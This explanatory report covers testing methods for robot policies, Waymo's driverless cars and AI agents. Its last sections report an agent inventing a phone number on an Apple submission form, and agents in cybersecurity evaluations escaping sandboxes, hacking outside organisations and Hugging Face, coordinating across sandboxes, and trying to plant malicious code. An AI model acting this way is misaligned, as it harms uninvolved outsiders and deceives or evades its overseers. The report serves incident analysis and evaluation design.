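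Both terms are uncertain, so the tester calculates a confidence interval for each, then adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends. If the rectifier lies between −24 and +4 points and the simulated average between 74% and 82%, the real success rate lies between 50% and 86%. For 90% confidence, the two intervals' chances of being wrong may add up to 10%. Badithela and colleagues assign about nine tenths of that 10% to the rectifier's interval, because it is based on far fewer runs.

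A betting method produces the intervals. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%. The tester rules out every value against which the gambler reaches $10, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. This works even with few trials, as long as the scores have known upper and lower limits.

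The main version of SureSim uses the paired and extra runs together to compute a single interval, instead of adding two intervals. This makes better use of each simulation, and the results below come from this version.

### When simulation helps

With real trials alone, the variance of the estimated average is Var(Y)/n. The two-stage estimate has variance

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

If the developer runs enough extra simulations, the second term almost disappears. Simulation then helps if the paired difference varies less than the real score. Writing σ for the standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between paired scores gives

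Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f,

which is smaller than σ_Y² when

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y).

If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation between them must exceed 0.5. This condition doesn't depend on the simulator's average error. A simulator whose scores are always exactly 10 points too high would be ideal, because one paired trial would be enough to measure the error.

The table shows two simulators that both fit the example above, with 65% real and 75% simulated success in 40 pairs.

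| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 24 | 20 |
| Success only on the real robot | 2 | 6 |
| Success only in simulation | 6 | 10 |
| Failure in both | 8 | 4 |
| Correlation between paired outcomes | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 7.0 points | 10.0 points |

The estimate is 68% with either simulator. The real trials alone give a standard error of 7.5 points. Adding Simulator 1 improves precision about as much as running six more real trials would. Adding Simulator 2 reduces precision to about that of 23 real trials, so the developer would do better to ignore it.

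This trial-by-trial correlation differs from the correlation of about 0.9 reported for PolaRiS, which compares the average scores of several policies. A simulator could match every policy's real success rate exactly, even if its failures occurred in situations unrelated to those where the real robot fails. The correlation between the policies' averages would then be 1, while the correlation between one policy's paired outcomes would be 0. The simulator would rank policies perfectly, but using it in SureSim would double the variance that comes from the paired trials. A developer could use such a simulator's scores directly, without the correction, but would need many real trials to establish that the scores are accurate.

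Individual outcomes are hard to predict because a policy can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot. They also averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, shifting the object within a 2 cm square. Averaging makes the simulated score vary less, which also lowers the correlation with real outcomes required for simulation to help.

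### Tests on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. A program made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they took about 2,100 objects from an existing library. They gave policies partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The policy tried each object in five positions, and the average counted as one result, so 60 paired results required 300 real runs. The second policy was π0, further trained on seven objects. Each of its results was a single real run with one object in one position.

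| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160, or by about 14%. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so this corresponds to needing about 27% fewer real trials. Based on the variances alone, the saving could be up to 48%. The actual saving is smaller partly because the interval is designed to remain valid with few trials.

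In the third case, the simulator's average was close to the real one, with π0 scoring 93% in simulation and 98% in reality, but it predicted individual results too poorly to help. It couldn't predict which objects would be difficult. The fourth position was hard in both settings, so much of the 0.59 correlation probably came from that position. π0 also failed so rarely in the other three positions that the real trials already gave a fairly precise estimate. A simulator that saves real trials early in development may therefore stop helping as the policy improves.

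Running more simulations also helps only up to a point. With π0 in four positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 simulations. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the uncertainty from the 60 pairs remained.

### Giving the simulator less weight

SureSim counts the simulated scores at full weight, which is why a weak simulator can make the estimate worse. A few months earlier, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, had proposed multiplying them by a weight that depends on the correlation. With the best weight and k extra simulations, the variance is

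(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)).

When real and simulated scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there are many simulations, giving the simulated scores the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by 25%, but giving them full weight doesn't reduce it if both sets of scores vary equally. If the correlation is zero, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the real trials.

The benefit varied greatly between robots. For a driving system, the correlation between real and simulated measurements was above 0.9, and the variance fell by up to 83%. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 200 pairs with 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

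Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real score from the simulated score and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculated that 145 pairs could now give as precise an estimate as 200 real tests alone. That figure excludes the 50 training pairs. Including them, the developer needs 195 real tests instead of 200, which is consistent with the drop in variance of only 6% that the researchers measured.

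The best weight is also unknown, and the developer has to estimate it from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, challenge the claim that a weighted estimate always improves on real data alone. For data that follow a bell curve, they show that it does so only if the correlation exceeds

1/√(n − 2).

The threshold is 0.16 with 40 pairs and 0.35 with 10, so the method is less dependable when there are fewer real trials. They also show that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval can make the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested Sim2Val on artificial data with a known average. In some settings, its intervals missed that average too often as the number of simulated results grew.

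### Doing without pairs

Pairing requires the developer to recreate each real situation in the simulator. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) couldn't do this for the block-stacking test in *X4Val* because they had no motion-tracking equipment to measure exactly where the blocks lay. Instead, they trained a model to predict success from a picture of the starting scene, first on 5,000 simulated runs and then on 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real starting scenes without running the robot, which is much quicker than a full trial.

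The calculation resembles SureSim's, with the model's predictions in place of the simulated scores. The average prediction for the 200 photographs is the first term, and the 100 real runs provide the correction. To avoid biasing the correction, Luo and colleagues predicted each real result with a model that had not trained on it. The estimate's variance was consistently lower than with the real runs alone. However, the confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they lack SureSim's guarantee for small samples.

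In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) also do without pairs. They use many simulators and take only an average score and a variance from each. The imaginary gambler uses these numbers to place bets, but only real trials settle them. After each trial, the simulators that predicted it better get more influence on the next bet. If all the simulators are bad, the gambler makes money slowly and the interval stays wide but valid. The developer can check the interval after every trial and stop at any time.

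Their longer paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), reports intervals 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with up to 30 trials. SureSim isn't among the nine, because most of the tests had no paired data. In most of the tests, the "simulators" were mathematical distributions that didn't model the robot, so the narrower intervals may come more from trying many plausible averages and variances than from knowledge of how the robot behaves.

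Developers can also run fewer real trials by choosing them more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with at most 100 trials, varying the camera angle, table height and object position. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator is least accurate. SureSim's calculation would then have to account for some situations being more likely to be chosen than others, because it assumes that the tester picks the paired situations at random.

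### What the guarantee covers

SureSim's interval is valid only if both the paired and the extra situations are independent random samples from the distribution the developer cares about. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. They treated their 120 objects as representative of kitchen objects and took the extra objects from a different collection, after removing types such as plates that had no real counterpart.

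The choice of objects may have affected the result. In four positions, π0 scored 82.5% on the real objects, 82.0% on their simulated copies and 77.2% on the extra simulated objects. The two-stage estimate is therefore 77.7%, almost five points below the real score. This adjustment is sensible if the 120 real objects happened to be easier than kitchen objects in general, but it introduces an error if the extra simulated objects were unusually hard. The paired trials aren't enough to tell which is the case.

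The method corrects for poor fidelity but not for missing coverage. Suppose one object in ten in real kitchens is a drinking glass, neither set of situations includes any glasses, and the robot drops every glass. If the 68% from the earlier example is accurate for everything else, the real success rate is 61%. More trials with the same kinds of object would only narrow the interval around 68%.

The guarantee also covers only the average score. Luo and colleagues warn in *Sim2Val* that an average may not reflect what matters for safety. For example, a policy that misses its grasp once in fifty runs can have the same success rate as one that hits somebody's hand once in fifty.

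## Automated driving: testing for rare and severe failures

The failures that matter most in a driverless car are too rare to show up in an average. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. An automated car that killed people ten times as often would still complete more than 99.9999% of its miles without a death. Developers therefore need either to test over an enormous number of miles or to make dangerous situations more common in tests than on the road.

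### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They used the bound for an unbroken series of passes, with miles in place of runs. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the confidence level, the number of miles is

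n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For human drivers, R is 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

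Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in the calculation, but the formula assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo has changed its software and added cities along the way, so its total combines the records of several different systems. The human death rate also covers every kind of road and includes motorcyclists, whereas Waymo drove all of these miles in five urban areas.

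### From recordings to an empty driver's seat

Developers usually work through a sequence of tests before running cars without a driver, and they go back to the earlier tests whenever the software changes.

| Test | What the car meets | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | Recorded traffic that can't react | Many real situations at little cost | How others would respond to a different action |
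| Interactive simulation | Simulated road users that react | The consequences of the car's own choices | Whether real people react the same way |
| Closed track | A real road with staged hazards | Real brakes, tyres and sensors | Any hazard that nobody staged |
| Supervised road driving | Real traffic, with a person ready to take over | Situations that nobody planned | What would have happened without the takeover |
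| Driverless service | Real traffic and passengers, with remote staff | The whole operation, including remote help | Little, but the public bears the failures |

Replayed logs become unreliable once the test car behaves differently from the recorded one. Suppose the recorded car drove at 30 mph with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software slows by 3 metres per second because a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. A real driver behind would slow down too, but the recorded car behind keeps its speed and hits the test car after about seven seconds. The scorer registers a collision that would probably not have happened on a real road.

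The error can also hide a fault in the new software. If the old software hesitated at a junction, another driver may have waved it through and waited. New software that pushes in will find the same gap in the replay, because the recorded driver waits whatever the car does. Replay is therefore most reliable for testing what the car detects, and for the moments before its path departs from the recorded one.

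Interactive simulation removes this problem but needs realistic road users. A simulated driver that always gives way makes the test too easy, much as GPT-4o did when it simulated the customers in τ-bench.

Supervised road testing depends on the safety driver. In March 2018, a test vehicle with a safety driver on board struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board examined how the company oversaw its safety driver as well as what the software could do, according to the agency's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. Even when a safety driver takes over successfully, testers don't see what the car would have done, so developers estimate it afterwards using simulation.

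California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A Waymo application for driverless testing covers the intended operating conditions, the area, the procedures for dealing with police, and the communication link to the car. It also outlines training for the remote staff who help cars in difficulty, including supervised practice and a simulated escalation. Testing should cover these staff as well as the software, because the car may act on what they tell it.

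### Making dangerous miles common

Importance sampling, as in the example of the shop's fraudsters, reduces the number of miles a simulator has to drive. Let p(x) be the real probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the test. If Fᵢ is 1 when run i ends in a collision and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated collision rate over n runs is

(1/n) Σ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 separate miles with these invented frequencies and results.

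| Situation | Real frequency | Runs in the test | Collisions | Weight of each collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 1 mile in 10,000 | 4,500 | 9 | 0.000222 |
| A child runs into the road | 1 mile in 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 90 | 0.00000222 |
| Ordinary driving | Nearly every mile | 1,000 | 0 | About 10 |

The car collided in about 1% of the runs. The weighted collisions add up to 0.0022, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives 22 collisions per 100 million miles. Without importance sampling, the tester would have to simulate about 4.5 million miles to expect a single collision. Cut-ins account for 20 of the 22 collisions and children for 2, although in the test the car hit a child ten times as often as it collided in a cut-in. The tester should report the two separately, because hitting a child is far worse than damaging a car.

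Now suppose the simulator has no broken traffic lights. On the road, the car meets one every 100,000 miles and collides in 10% of those cases, which adds 100 collisions per 100 million miles. The real total is 122, but the estimate stays at 22, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 35. More runs would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 22. The tester can discover the omission only by comparing the simulator's list of situations with an outside source, such as records from cars already on the road.

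The estimate of 22 in the last row of the table can also mislead, because it relies on ordinary driving being almost perfectly safe, and 1,000 miles without a collision are far too few to establish that. A single collision in those miles would have a weight of about 10 and would multiply the estimate by roughly 4,500. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester already has a good idea of which situations are dangerous.

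### A thousand to a hundred thousand times faster

A drive includes many choices by other road users, and its weight is the product of the ratios for each choice. If a tester makes a dangerous choice twice as likely at each of fifty moments, a drive in which all fifty dangerous choices occur has a weight of (1/2)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Other drives have much larger weights, so a handful of runs can determine the estimate.

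Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*) by changing as few moments as possible. The surrounding cars drove normally most of the time, and a trained model chose when one of them should do something dangerous. With three altered moments instead of fifty, the weight in the example is 1/8. To train the model, the researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the driving data and joined the critical ones. They then tested a real car on two tracks while a computer added simulated traffic to what the car's software received.

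They claimed that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That would cut 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000, although the study estimated crash rates, not death rates. The acceleration reduces random error but doesn't make the traffic model more accurate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the test will estimate only half the true rate of collisions caused by cut-ins, however many runs it includes.

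Later work has addressed both the traffic model and the choice of dangerous moments. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to crash and nearly crash as often as real ones do. In the 2024 work on state-dependent importance sampling, the choice of disturbance depends on what the system is doing at that moment.

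### When any crash will do

A developer deciding whether to release new software may need to find failures more than to estimate how often they occur, because an engineer can fix a fault before anyone works out how common it is. To check whether the car drives past stopped school buses, the developer could vary the traffic, the lights and the position of the children, searching for the combination that makes the car travel farthest while a bus's stop arm is out.

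Such a search often turns up crashes that nobody could avoid. If a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a car travelling at 30 mph, the collision doesn't reveal a fault in the software. The tester needs a standard for what a good driver would have done. Waymo has used both real crashes that involved human drivers and a model of an attentive human.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They simulated Waymo's software in place of the driver who had started the crash and, separately, in place of the driver who had to respond. The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, made 4 less severe and didn't change the other 3, in which another vehicle hit it from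 behind.

The result of 52 out of 52 puts an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate among crashes of that kind, if they are independent. But the set contains only situations in which people crashed, so the test measures which human errors the car avoids and misses any new errors it makes. Waymo employees also wrote the paper, so an outside replication would be valuable.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its model of an attentive driver, the company estimated that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

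This comparison covers the reaction to the child but takes the car's speed of 17 mph as given. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might already have slowed down. Braking from 17 to 6 mph removes as much energy as braking to a stop from about 16 mph, so at 15 mph the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached the child. The federal investigation covers the car's intended behaviour near schools, including its speed, which affects the result more than a fraction of a second in reaction time.

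### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Once a service is running, its developer can compare its actual crash rates with those of human drivers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

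Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles using the same method. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers. If the human figure is accurate, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

To make the comparison fairer, Waymo uses human crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% that aren't reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with it. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

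The improvement was also much larger for some types of crash than for others. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the 88 a human driver may have run into the back of its car.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. But they describe past versions of the software and include only collisions. Hundreds of violations of a rule that protects children would not affect either number if none led to a collision.

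### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

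Waymo's cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September.

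The fault came from combining an old feature with a new prediction method. A developer who tested the predictions alone could have found them more accurate than before and still missed the effect on school buses. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Those miles came before the August release, so they provided no direct evidence about how that release would behave.

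Regulators' public documents don't show what Waymo tested before the release. The recall report describes no earlier tests with school buses, and says of the correction only that it followed "successful validation". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to the behaviour. NHTSA made the same request about the Santa Monica collision, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, apparently because of redaction.

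The missing record matters because the possible explanations call for different fixes. If the simulator had no stopped school buses, Waymo needed to add them. If it had buses but the simulated traffic never triggered the faulty prediction, the traffic needed to be more realistic. The car may also have driven past a simulated stopped bus and the test recorded a pass because the scoring checked only for collisions.

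A rough calculation shows how easily a test could miss the fault by chance. Waymo is aware of 12 citations related to it between 25 September and 14 November, and says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, they met about 14,000 in those seven weeks, or about 1,200 per citation. At that rate, a test with 300 randomly chosen encounters would have had a 78% chance of finding no failures, and about 3,600 encounters would have been needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The true failure rate may be higher, because some violations bring no citation. NHTSA also asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which would replace the assumed 2,000 a week with an actual count.

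### After the software fix

Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The violations continued, and the Austin school district counted five in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, although some of those cars may not yet have received the update (Claims Journal, 2025). Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, gave the district's total as 19 by late November in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The total had reached 23 by the end of January.

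NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case from 12 January 2026 that had a different immediate cause. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

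A simulator can't produce this failure if its remote staff always answer correctly. The tester could add wrong answers at the rate real staff make mistakes, then check whether the car still moves when its own cameras show an extended stop arm. Obeying every answer would make the car no more reliable than the person answering, but overruling the staff too readily could leave it stuck in the situations Waymo employs them to resolve.

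Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA later opened a formal review of the recall because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the correction was complete (*Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*). The correction may have removed the fault Waymo described and left others in place. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the causes of the later cases may stay unclear for some time.

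In a reply to the review quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many school buses the cars met, and they meet fewer when schools close for the summer. If the old rate was one citation per 1,200 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,600 encounters without a citation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

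### Many cars in one power cut

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and that the power cut had caused a backlog of these requests.

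If this explanation is right, a test with a single car could have missed the problem. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request. A single car at a dark junction gets its answer in 30 seconds and passes the test every time. If 200 cars ask at once, the workers can answer only 40 a minute, so the last car waits five minutes in the middle of the junction. Traffic queuing behind the stopped cars can also bring other cars to a halt.

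Importance sampling that simulates one car at a time would also miss this failure, even if the simulator included dark traffic lights at the right frequency. The weights correct for how often each car meets a dark light, but not for hundreds of cars meeting them in the same minute. The tester has to simulate the whole fleet together with its remote staff, then increase the number of simultaneous requests until the waiting time becomes unacceptable.

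Stopping is a sensible response when a single car on a quiet street cannot determine how to proceed, but during a power cut it can obstruct fire engines, ambulances and other traffic. A scorer that records every stop without a collision as safe would give the car full marks in both cases.

### Reducing where the car may drive

Two recalls in 2026 concerned other unusual conditions. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In the other recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

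Waymo had not finished a software fix for either fault when it announced the recalls. According to NHTSA, it responded to the flooding in the meantime by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps. It also restricted freeway driving because of the construction zones. These measures bring the deployment distribution closer to the conditions the car can handle without changing the car, and a developer can apply them much faster than a new software release.

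This works only if the company can recognise the condition before the car reaches it. Waymo can keep its cars off fast roads when heavy rain is forecast, but power cuts are not forecast, and cars already on the road when one happens still have to get through the next junction.

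## Tests that can affect outsiders

People who share the road with a driverless car haven't agreed to help test it, but in California a public authority has to permit the test first. Tests of software agents often need no such permit, even when the agent can send emails, submit forms or reach other companies' computers. Some evaluators intend their agents to contact outsiders. In several tests in 2026, agents reached outsiders when the evaluators believed this was impossible, or did unexpected things to them.

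### An app for Apple's store

CRUX is a project by Kapoor and colleagues to test agents regularly on long, real tasks. In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the publishing process than in the code. That process includes certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by people the agent doesn't control.

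The agent wrote an app for breathing exercises and submitted it to Apple in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

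People stepped in five times. Four were unavoidable, because Apple's rules required a person or the software running the agent had crashed. The fifth followed the agent's first error, when it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. After asking for help, it found a stored key and carried on.

Nobody intervened after the agent's second error because nobody noticed it at the time. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers later found the invented number in the logs.

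Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that this was a test and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They argue that this does little harm in a test of ability, because an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can. This argument is convincing for the app, but the phone number is evidence about the agent's honesty. They acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent a number instead of asking for one. They could check by repeating the task without counting requests for help.

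Apple's review was also a lenient test of the agent's work. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its screenshot in the store has visible formatting errors. Since the reviewers raised no serious objections, the run doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

### What an open-world evaluation can show

Kapoor and colleagues call tests like this open-world evaluations and describe them by five features. The agent works among live users, services or platforms. It is given only one or a few tasks, which would each take a person days or weeks. People may help it with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and the evaluators rely mainly on reading the logs. No single feature decides whether a test qualifies. The researchers include an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game because it fits most of the description, although it ran in a sandbox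 (a sealed-off computing environment).

These tests are meant to complement benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks. A benchmark can overstate an agent's ability because developers can train the agent for any task precise enough to score automatically, and because it leaves out much of the vagueness of real work. It can understate ability because a developer who runs hundreds of tasks can't spend $1,000 on each or help the agent past a login screen. An average score also doesn't show what the agent could do at its best.

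Evidence of what an agent can do at its best is useful to Apple even if the agent is unreliable. A single success, like a single failure in a real shop, rules out only rates below 5%. But even at a 5% success rate, a spammer paying $25 per attempt could publish an app for about $500, plus the cost of setting up the agent and checking on the review, so Apple has reason to prepare now. A company that wants an agent to publish its next app needs to know the success rate, and measuring it would take many more runs.

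Kapoor and colleagues list seven limits of their approach:

- Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly.
- A few runs can't rank agents, because luck may matter more than the difference between them.
- A success under favourable conditions says little about a typical attempt.
- Judging the work takes expertise and time.
- People and programs that read long logs will miss things.
- Human help blurs how much the agent did itself.
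- The internet changes, so the same task may be easier next year.

All seven items on the list concern what the evaluator can learn, so it omits the burden on outsiders. The researchers did take some care to limit that burden. They stopped their two rehearsals before the submission stage to spare Apple's reviewers, and they required the agent to get their approval before releasing the app. They also told Apple's security team about the results four weeks before publishing them, but by then Apple's reviewers had already handled the app.

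Daily checks like those in CRUX can come too late to protect outsiders. In AI Village, another open-world project, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first as it works and send an alert if something goes wrong.

### Agents that left the test

AI developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, so that they know which safeguards a release needs. The agent receives a practice network with invented targets and has to find a hidden piece of text. To measure its full ability, evaluators switch off some of the public version's safeguards. If the agent gets out of the practice network, outsiders face a less restrained agent than the one normally available to customers. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of evaluation, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold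 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models entered the systems of three real organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the agents connected to the internet. Both companies believed that the agents had no access, and the prompt said so. The earliest incident dates from April, but nobody noticed until July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs. It found six that had reached outsiders. The affected organisations hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

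Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and the sample would have needed about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance. It would have been much easier to test the connection directly, by having a short program on each practice machine try to reach an outside address before the first run.

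Meta had a similar incident. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that a configuration error by Irregular, its testing partner, gave one of Meta's models internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the other company's internal systems. Developers who share a testing partner can be exposed to the same mistakes, so each has reason to check the test environment for itself.

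OpenAI's sandbox failed even though the company had tested it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board from separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July.

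OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team repaired a service that the agents had overloaded, and evaluations resumed before the people in charge understood that isolation had failed. OpenAI discovered the wider problem only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

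The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake. It deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't expect them to use that access against real people, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at outsiders. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

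AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, and that isolation held. But AISI was wrong about how the agents would behave on the open internet. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

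Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are a poor basis for estimating how often either model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

### Testing the isolation first

Evaluators need to test that an environment is isolated before they put an agent in it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that Anthropic has asked its testing partners to adopt. By default, the environment should connect only to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. This check would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's own incidents.

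A test of isolation might not have caught the flaws in OpenAI's sandbox, because it reveals only the ways out that somebody tries. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model being tested try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation may include thousands of runs.

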